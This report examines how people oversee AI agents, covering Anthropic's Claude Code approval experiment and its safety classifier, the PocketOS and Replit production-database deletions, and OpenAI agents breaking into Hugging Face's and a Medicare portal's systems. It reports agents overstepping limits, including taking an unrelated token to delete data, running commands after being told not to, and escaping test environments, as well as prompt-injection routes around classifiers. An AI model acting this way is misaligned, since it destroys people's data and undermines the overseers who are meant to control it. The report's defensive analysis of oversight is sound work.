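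The shutdown of 14 May shows how much harm such a measure can do. PwC considers it the most pragmatic option, because the HSE's open network and lack of planning left no realistic way to isolate only some parts. But the order also applied to hospitals whose own systems might have been usable. One of them, "Hospital B", hired outside specialists to check its systems instead of waiting for central instructions. It regained access and was able to provide critical radiotherapy within the first week. PwC describes this hospital as unaffected in one passage but lists it among those with encrypted files in another, so how far the infection spread there is unclear. The harm done by the shutdown also cannot be separated from the harm the ransomware would have done anyway.

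This evidence concerns switching off a national network, which is a much bigger step than isolating one workstation. It supports acting earlier, since the HSE left one infected machine connected in March and had to disconnect everything in May.

False alarms are the more serious difficulty. In the example above, a rule that isolated a machine after every alert would wrongly disconnect up to a thousand machines a day, and no hospital could work like that. Automatic isolation is defensible only for alerts that are very rarely wrong, such as a known attack tool running without authorisation. The hospital also has to know what each machine is for. The HSE did not have a complete, up-to-date register of its applications and the clinical services that depended on them, so a program could not have reliably told an office computer from one that a ward couldn't do without.

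An attacker could also exploit the rule by triggering alerts on important machines so that the defence shuts the machines down. In separate guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that automated actions without adequate safeguards can open new paths for attack.

A hospital could therefore let software isolate ordinary workstations at once and immediately tell a person, who can reconnect them. For servers and clinical equipment, the software could block the suspicious program but ask a person before cutting the connection. People would then be on the loop where a mistake does little harm and in the loop where it may affect patients. Asking first only works if the person can judge the alert better than the HSE's team could in 2021.

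### Australia's advice on agents in cyber defence

On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on using AI agents in cyber defence. It was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models broke out of their intended environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agency still thinks agents could greatly strengthen defenders. It recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

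The agency wants human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" and clear approval points for higher-risk activities. It considers oversight especially important when an action may affect sensitive information, operational systems or critical business processes. Organisations should also be able to review and reverse an agent's actions, and to interrupt or stop the agent.

The advice lists no individual responses, such as blocking a program, disabling an account or isolating a machine, so each organisation has to decide which ones count as high-impact. Isolating a hospital's laboratory server probably would, since it affects an operational system, but isolating an office workstation is harder to classify. The advice also does not discuss the harm that can occur while an agent waits for approval.

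Two later publications from the same agency give differing guidance. A notice of 28 July promotes advice on isolating vital operational systems from other networks. According to the notice, this can contain attacks in progress and maintain essential services. Engineers prepare this isolation in advance, so the advice gives little support to letting an agent improvise. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended keeping a human in the loop to "review, approve and monitor agent actions", in a passage that begins with advice to individuals. Applied literally to a hospital's defences, this would require someone to approve isolating an infected workstation at 1 a.m., an hour when the HSE had nobody watching its antivirus alerts.

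## The Claude Code study of approving commands one at a time

The Australian advice to have a person approve an agent's actions depends on that person refusing the dangerous ones. Unlike the HSE's staff, an approver has no deadline, but still has to read and understand each request. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse a dangerous command. It appeared in an article announcing that the company's coding agent would stop asking for most approvals by default.

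The agent, Claude Code, writes and tests software on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it edits a file or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Administrators also use shell commands to patch servers and delete backups. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, makes most of these decisions and blocks actions it judges dangerous. Users who keep watching are then "on the loop", supervising the agent, rather than "in the loop", approving each action.

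### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, away from their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

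The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue and resembles the decline Mackworth found in people watching a dial. However, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of why the testers missed so many. If they had all kept to the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still approved 874.

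It is unclear whether the testers didn't read the command or read it and thought it harmless. People don't lose their technical knowledge during a session, so the later decline probably reflects less attention or less willingness to refuse. The low rate at the start could have either cause.

### What a person adds to the classifier

An agency could use both checks and run a command only if neither the classifier nor a person objects. According to the article's counts, this would have stopped 800 commands that testers approved but the classifier blocked, and 6 that the classifier allowed but testers refused. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

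| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2 per cent. Adding their check to the classifier's raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, and the two together stopped 943 commands.

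If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 13.6 per cent of the commands the classifier missed, the same share as they caught of all commands. That would be about 16 commands, for a joint catch rate of 90.5 per cent. They actually caught fewer, probably because some commands are hard for both to catch.

Suppose that 80 of 100 dangerous commands are blatant and 20 are disguised. The classifier blocks 89 of them: all 80 blatant ones and 9 disguised ones. A person refuses about 14, or one in six of the blatant commands and one in twenty of the disguised ones. The 11 commands that the classifier misses are all disguised, so the person catches only one in twenty of them. Nearly all the commands that the person refuses are ones the classifier would have blocked anyway.

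*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a command that neither a person nor a classifier can judge from its text. The command, a standard one for clearing out old build files and rebuilding a program, follows instructions in a separate file. Those instructions delete only the build files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another, and the command looks the same in both.

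Chance is unlikely to explain the low number, because if errors were independent, fewer than one in a hundred such studies would find six or fewer extra catches. This calculation assumes the dangerous commands differed from one another. Anthropic's article doesn't list them, and if the vendor reused a few commands, the 116 misses may represent only a few distinct cases.

The table also shows why letting a person overrule the classifier could be risky. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that it blocked. A person who knew that the classifier had blocked a command would presumably be more careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

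### How the classifier decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode allows file reads, file searches and actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set without a check. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers normally keep a history of these files and can undo changes. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

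It works in two stages:

1. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. On its own, it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests.
2. If the filter flags an action, the model looks at it again and reasons step by step. This reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 per cent, but lets through some dangerous ones that the filter had caught.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. More than twenty default rules cover actions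 such as permanently destroying data, sending it externally, switching off logs and bypassing reviews.

In the patching job described earlier, the classifier would receive the administrator's request to install the update and the agent's command to delete the snapshots, but not the list of files that shows whether another backup exists. It would probably block the deletion anyway, since the administrator never asked for it and it may be irreversible. Withholding the agent's explanation is an advantage here, because a human reviewer who reads that the agent is removing "expired" snapshots may well be reassured.

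When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve commands one at a time, which the testers did so badly. If no user is at the screen, it stops. If the classifier mistakenly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, it would take about 5,000 of them to produce twenty mistaken blocks, so a session that reaches that limit deserves some suspicion. An agency would do better to find out why the blocks occurred before letting the agent continue. The limits also don't protect against harmful actions that the classifier misses, because these don't count as blocks.

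### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier's error rate depends heavily on what it has to judge. Anthropic tested it on its employees' work and on simulated data theft. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it in a two-week pilot, which it describes briefly in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not.

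| Actions tested | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | not applicable | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% | not applicable |
| 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not applicable |
| 1,053 commands shown to testers | 11% | not published |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | not published |
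| 253 actions in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 31.9% of those that reached the classifier |

Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by the agent. But it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, which didn't give it permission to overwrite their history.

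Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These figures come from Anthropic, as Apollo's account gives no error rates. Apollo's account describes several problems that remain difficult, including what counts as a user's consent during a task that runs for days.

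Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's rate. They tested the classifier in April 2026, before the improvements Anthropic announced in August. More than a third of the actions in their test never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. When the agent lacked the usual command for a task, it often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful ones.

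The rate of 89 per cent therefore applies to commands that are clearly dangerous. Much of an administrator's work is closer to the ambiguous cases, such as deciding which of several similar servers a request refers to. Nobody has measured how well people would do on Ji and colleagues' tasks, so that study's result isn't evidence in favour of human reviewers either.

### Approval rates in everyday use

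Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in its earlier article, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. However, if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of prompts and someone who reads nothing approves 100 per cent, so the approval rate hardly distinguishes them. The experiment is better evidence because the vendor knew which command should have been refused.

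Users' settings are better evidence of how they feel about the prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

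Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because plans come up less often and describe the whole task. This suggests that the same people do use judgement when they are asked a different kind of question. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in it.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using data from users who had agreed to share it. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. Serious harm means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live production database.

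These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates for all sessions are presumably much lower. The comparison also isn't randomised. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed this advice, they did their riskiest work in manual mode, which would produce more serious harm there even if both modes were equally safe. The monitoring may also have flagged some auto mode sessions for actions the classifier had blocked, which would add harmless sessions to the auto mode group and lower its rate. The difference is therefore consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence to it.

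The productivity figure has a similar weakness. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The adopters may have been more active to begin with, and a count of proposals doesn't measure their quality or how many colleagues accepted. The claim that the agent gets more done without interruptions is still plausible. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

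### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic designed auto mode, paid for the experiment and published the results to support making auto mode the default. A vendor collected the data, which helps, but the article leaves out details such as how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the drop from 17 to 5 per cent partly reflects which testers got that far. The article calls the participants "professional testers" in the text but "developers" in a chart, so their expertise is uncertain.

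The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Someone who refused every prompt would catch every harmful command but be useless as a reviewer. The classifier's 0.4 per cent rate of blocking harmless commands, measured on other data, suggests that it didn't reach its 89 per cent catch rate by blocking everything. The testers probably approved almost everything, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

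The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, and they may have wanted to finish and collect their pay. This could have made them less careful. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The first effect seems stronger, so the catch rate for people who look after a system they depend on is probably higher than 13.6 per cent, though it would have to be several times higher to approach the classifier's rate.

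### The remaining 11 per cent

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post from the day after the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. How much this matters depends on how many dangerous commands the agent attempts and how much damage a single one can do.

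The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, almost eight times as many as the classifier, which let through 116. If the share of dangerous commands stayed the same, an agency that replaced reviewers like these with the classifier could therefore run nearly eight times as many commands without letting through more dangerous ones. A 25 per cent increase in output is far below that limit, so the agency would be safer on average, but this is not good enough for a database that it must not lose even once.

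Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running a test. The tool that fetches them is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. The command looks like ordinary preparation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop the attack.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides little evidence about how well the classifier works, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even when the testers switched off the permission checks, attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. Willison wants independent confirmation, and he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

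Anthropic recommends reviewing the agent's actions by hand for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its earlier article, it wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems. Vorwerck quotes one customer who follows this advice, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each action himself.

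The advice is hard to reconcile with a human catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Leaving auto mode removes the classifier, so the reviewer has to catch more than 89 per cent of clearly dangerous commands to do better than it did. An engineer who knows the system and checks a few commands slowly might manage this, and could also notice problems that don't show in the command itself. But no published experiment has tested such a reviewer.

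In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent of 107 practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. But when Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, those who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The two results are compatible, because someone can check deletions more carefully than other requests and still check them less carefully than a colleague does. Together, they suggest that an agency can't count on its administrators to be careful just because the system is important.

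The agency would be safer keeping the classifier running and asking a person only about the few actions whose failure it couldn't accept. The person would then have more time for each decision, and the classifier would still block most of the blatant mistakes.

### Similar studies

No independent group appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment. The nearest equivalent is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study, meaning that the researcher fixed its methods and hypotheses before collecting the data. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

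People who had to approve every action refused 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones, more than four times the testers' rate in Anthropic's experiment. Over a third of the requests were excessive, so this fits the finding from vigilance research that people are more likely to notice problems when problems are common. The participants also saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, which may have helped. But the studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most. Some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it, and most approved an unrequested call to the airport, which would do little harm.

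For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. Users still approved 46.1 per cent of the excessive actions. This is the best available evidence on what happens when a person makes the final decision after a good automatic check. The approval requests didn't recommend refusal, and a clear warning might have changed the result.

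*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports another controlled study, with 80 volunteers, but it compares approval screens with each other instead of comparing people with a classifier.

The surveys also suggest that many people don't read requests closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, so developers who check the finished work carefully don't necessarily take the same care with approvals along the way. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents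 were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of those who didn't). All these answers are self-reported, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

### What carries over to government administrators

A government administrator who approves an agent's commands has much the same task as the testers. Few of the requests are dangerous, and the administrator has other work to finish. In earlier research, neither expertise nor training reliably prevented automation bias, so there is little reason to expect public servants to avoid it. A rule that a person must approve every command is therefore weak evidence that someone is in control of the agent.

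The exact rates don't apply to administrators. Administrators know their own systems and have to answer for a failure, which should help, and they may receive fewer requests than a developer does. But the vendor planted clearly dangerous commands, while the deletion of old snapshots in the patching job looks like routine maintenance. Administrators could do worse than the testers on commands that look routine, despite their greater knowledge.

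An agency can measure this the same way, by occasionally showing its own reviewers a dangerous request that the system will never carry out and counting the refusals. About thirty such tests would be enough to tell a catch rate near 14 per cent from one above 50 per cent. The agency should also count how many harmless requests its reviewers refuse, a figure that Anthropic's article doesn't report for the testers.

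The classifier's results do not transfer directly either. By default, it treats only the agent's project folder as trusted, so it might block many legitimate actions on an agency's internal servers until someone specifies which servers to trust. Its default rules cover destroyed data, leaks and weakened security, and give it little basis for judging whether a decision about a citizen is lawful. If an agent had run Michigan's fraud process, the agency would have asked it to issue penalties, and the classifier would have had little basis for blocking them.

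Administrators also need to know which check is active. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Manual mode is the starting mode for automated runs without a user at the screen, for agents that an organisation builds with Anthropic's development kit, and for the configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. A health agency that stays in manual mode relies on its staff to catch dangerous commands unless it adds other safeguards.

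## The PocketOS database deletion and approval for irreversible actions

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company whose customers relied on that live data. The agent did not need anyone's approval to do so. Having a person approve each of an agent's commands works badly when there are hundreds of them and almost all are harmless. Requests to permanently delete a live database are much rarer, so a person could give them proper attention.

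### What happened at PocketOS

Car rental businesses use PocketOS's software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's chief executive, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X from the following day, describes this sequence:

1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers use them.
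2. It ran into a mismatch in the login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
3. It looked for a token, a digital key that gives software access to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
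5. The backups in the same volume disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane places it that afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database gives the same date. An ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), implies that it happened on Saturday by calling Sunday the day after the incident, but Saturday was when Crane published his post.

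ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, a page about a company event, says that Crane "watched" the agent delete the database. If that is literally true, he was on the loop and had nine seconds to understand the command and stop it. Slower deletions also leave little time. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

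Crane learned of the deletion quickly and says he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. But more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

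According to Leib, Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Cooper told ABC News that this took 30 minutes from when his team connected with Crane, which excludes most of the two days since the deletion. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, but PocketOS was without its recent data for longer. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion still wasn't fully reversible, because restoring the data couldn't undo the disruption at the rental counters that Saturday.

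### Where the accounts differ

Railway confirms the command and the missing safeguard in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the company. According to Abdelwahab, a deletion through Railway's API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately and customers could not undo it. The same deletion through Railway's website dashboard took effect after 48 hours.

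Crane says Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do, so every token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit tokens to a workspace, project or environment, but admits that the process of creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point. A token limited to staging would probably have protected the production database. But these limits restrict where a token works, and Crane wanted one that could only change domains.

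Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. Crane therefore had good reason to think the recent data was gone.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and the agent's own explanation is a poor substitute. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a system produces text from patterns and may try to appease the user. The explanation is more useful for the rule it quotes, which forbids "destructive/irreversible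 git commands" unless the user requests them. The rule refers to Git, which tracks versions of code, and doesn't mention storage volumes. The agent applied it to them only after the deletion.

### Instructions and enforced gates

An instruction in an agent's prompt makes some actions less likely, but once the model has chosen an action, nothing checks it against the instruction. An enforced gate is a check in the system that executes the action, such as a cloud provider's API or a database. It blocks or holds the action unless a condition is met, regardless of the model's reasoning. Crane calls prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and wants enforcement built into tokens and APIs.

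A clearer instruction might have helped PocketOS, but an incident in July 2025 suggests that wording alone isn't enough. An agent from Replit, which offers a platform for building software with AI, deleted a founder's production database. In *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, danilchenko counts this among four such deletions in ten months. It happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The freeze plainly prohibited deleting the database, but it was only a written instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed.

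Coding tools can also hold a command before it reaches the database or the cloud provider. Cursor advertises such guardrails, but Crane doesn't say whether he had set it to ask before running commands. He cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a bug in enforcing the tool's planning mode. These controls can therefore fail too, but engineers can test and repair them much more easily than they can a model's interpretation of an instruction.

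A gate also has to cover every way of taking the action. Railway's 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made through its website, and the agent used the API. The table compares the options; the entries for safeguards that were not in place are inferences.

| Safeguard | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | In place, but its wording covered only git commands | In place and clear, but the agent deleted the database anyway |
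| Credentials that don't permit deletion | Railway would have refused the command | The database would have refused the command |
| Approval outside the agent's session | The deletion would have waited for a person | The deletion would have waited, and the freeze was a reason to refuse |
| Delayed deletion | Crane could have cancelled it that afternoon | The founder could have cancelled it once he noticed |
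| Backup beyond the agent's reach | Existed, but Crane depended on Railway to restore it | Would have limited the loss to changes since the last copy |

### Controls for rare, irreversible actions

The first control is to give the agent credentials that cannot delete anything permanently. Cloud providers don't always make this easy. At Akamai, another cloud provider, deleting a volume "cannot be undone" and requires permission to read and write volumes, according to its documentation page *Delete a volume*. A token for managing domains would presumably lack that permission, but an agent that needs to change volumes could also delete them. An agency may therefore have to put its own service between the agent and the provider, and let only that service hold the key for deletions. The key must not be in any file the agent can read, since the PocketOS agent went looking for a key.

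The second control is approval by someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. Crane suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. An agent can also type a name, so the approval has to come from an account or device that the agent can't use. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes a partial version, in which Prisma's database tool detects an agent and blocks its most destructive commands until a person explicitly consents. This would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent sent its command directly to Railway. Prisma considers the measure insufficient and wants to make such actions impossible to start.

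For the most serious deletions, an agency can require two approvers. They should make different checks rather than both read the same screen, since automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. One could look up the volume's purpose in the agency's own register while the other confirms that a recent backup can be restored.

The third control is to delay the deletion. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier article by Abdelwahab, explains how the delay works on Railway's website. The system checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the user has set one up. It then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators, so that someone can cancel it. However, the published code deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks certain details. It would be safer to delay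 every deletion unless someone has specifically authorised an immediate one.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. Abdelwahab concludes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". This is too strong, because an agent with access to the database could still overwrite or empty its tables without deleting the volume. A 48-hour delay can also be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before an office that closes at weekends has read the email about the deletion. A government agency needs a delay longer than its longest holiday closure.

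If the other controls fail, the agency depends on its backups. They should be in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot access, and the agency should be able to restore them without its supplier's help. More frequent backups reduce how much data the agency can lose. With a nightly backup that survived the deletion, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings instead of three months.

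### Why approval can work here

If an agency's agents ask to delete five production volumes a month and two people each spend 20 minutes reviewing every request, the reviews take three hours and 20 minutes of staff time a month. Reviewing 200 ordinary commands the same way would take more than 130 hours. Approval fatigue should also be less of a problem with only five requests a month.

The command that deleted PocketOS's data contained the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and digits, but nothing about production. An approval request could easily make the consequence clear by showing that the volume contains the live customer database, that a service is using it and that the newest separate backup is three months old. Railway's system or the agency's records should supply this information, because the agent might have described the volume as "staging".

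Waiting usually does little harm, since keeping an unwanted volume for another day only uses some storage. In one exception, described in the Railway support thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user couldn't reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit, and there was no self-service way to end the 48-hour grace period early. An agency can avoid this by keeping spare storage.

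This argument for approval is based more on reasoning than on measurement. The testers in Anthropic's experiment also saw clearly dangerous commands and approved most of them. Fewer requests and better information should help, but an agency would still need to test its approvers with planted requests.

### When the danger is hard to recognise

Approval gates for irreversible actions may solve only the easy part of the problem, because many harmful actions look harmless. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how another Railway customer lost data through the same API command eleven days before the PocketOS incident. The customer had two conflicting volumes and meant to delete one, but chose the wrong one, which held the production data. An approver who asked only whether the customer wanted to delete a volume would not have caught the mistake, because the customer did want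 to delete one.

This supports the argument in O'Reilly's *When an agent deletes the production database* that AI amplifies existing weaknesses and isn't itself the cause. The weakness in Railway's API existed without an agent. But the agent also contributed to the deletion, since a person working on a staging problem would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and use it to delete a volume.

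A gate only has to recognise a deletion, whether or not it is a mistake, which is far easier than the judgement Anthropic's classifier has to make. The approver still has to spot the mistake, and a screen showing which of the two volumes had received new data that day would probably have helped antjanlaban. A delay would have helped even if the approver had missed the mistake, because the loss was obvious soon afterwards. A Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. It is unclear why the disaster backups that saved PocketOS weren't an option, which is another reason not to depend on a supplier's copies.

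The objection is stronger for actions that destroy data without an explicit command to delete it. An agent can overwrite a table, shorten how long backups are kept or delete the only key to encrypted files. An agency can require approval for these actions, and for deleting snapshots as in the patching job, but its list will never be complete. Separate backups protect the data even if nobody recognises the danger at the time.

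Backups don't help against harm like Michigan's wrong fraud findings, which involved no lost data. Having two people spend 20 minutes on each of more than 60,000 findings would also have required a great deal of extra staff time.

### A government records system

Suppose a benefits agency uses an agent to move its case files to new storage. The agent finds 40,000 files that appear to be duplicates and asks to delete them. It has compared only the file names, and 300 of the files are letters from claimants whose file names match another file's but whose contents differ.

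The approver would see a sensible request to remove duplicates, and opening 50 files at random would give only a 31 per cent chance of finding any of the 300. The gate should therefore compare the full contents of the files automatically and report how many differ. It should also block deletion of any file the agency must keep by law. A records officer can then decide whether the agency may destroy the rest, and an administrator can check that the backup works.

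After approval, the system could hide the files for 30 days before destroying them, so that staff can recover a letter they find missing. This period is too short for old case files, which may go unopened for years. In 2017, Michigan's agency was still reviewing cases from 2013. The separate backup should therefore last as long as someone might need the file to challenge a decision, within the limits of privacy law.

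Hiding a file is also the right first response if the file exposes someone's personal data. The agent can hide it immediately without approval because staff can reverse that, and the decision to destroy the file can wait. For ordinary corrections to a record, the system can keep the previous version and let the agent proceed. A correction that triggers a payment or a letter to a claimant needs its own check first.

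The agency should test these protections before it relies on them. *9 seconds to zero misbehaving AI*, an article by the security consultancy LMG Security, recommends checking whether an agent with production access could also wipe the backups. An administrator can create a dummy case file and a dummy backup, then try to delete both with the agent's credentials through the website, the API and the database. Every attempt should fail or wait for approval.

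## How long it took people to notice agents in other organisations' systems

An approval gate covers only actions that someone has listed in advance. For all other actions, an agency depends on a person on the loop. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The people responsible took days or months to find out.

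None of these agents worked for a government agency. OpenAI was running them to train or test its models, without some of the safeguards in its public products, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an agency's own agent would do such things. They are better evidence of how quickly people notice, because OpenAI knows its models well and probably has more security staff than most agencies.

### When monitoring can prevent harm

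A person on the loop can prevent harm only if D + U + I is less than H, where D is the detection delay, U is the time staff need to understand the problem and decide what to do, I is the time from their decision until the agent stops, and H is the time until the harm is complete.

The slowest of the three steps matters most. Suppose an alarm reaches a person after 5 minutes, the person needs 50 minutes to work out what it means, and stopping the agent takes another 5. An alarm twice as fast would save two and a half minutes, but a rule to stop the agent before investigating could save most of the hour.

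An agency can also lengthen H, as a delay on deletions would have done for PocketOS. Early signs of trouble have a similar effect, because staff can start responding before the harmful action. If the harm builds up gradually, a late response still prevents the rest of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI did not pay for the work but provided free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

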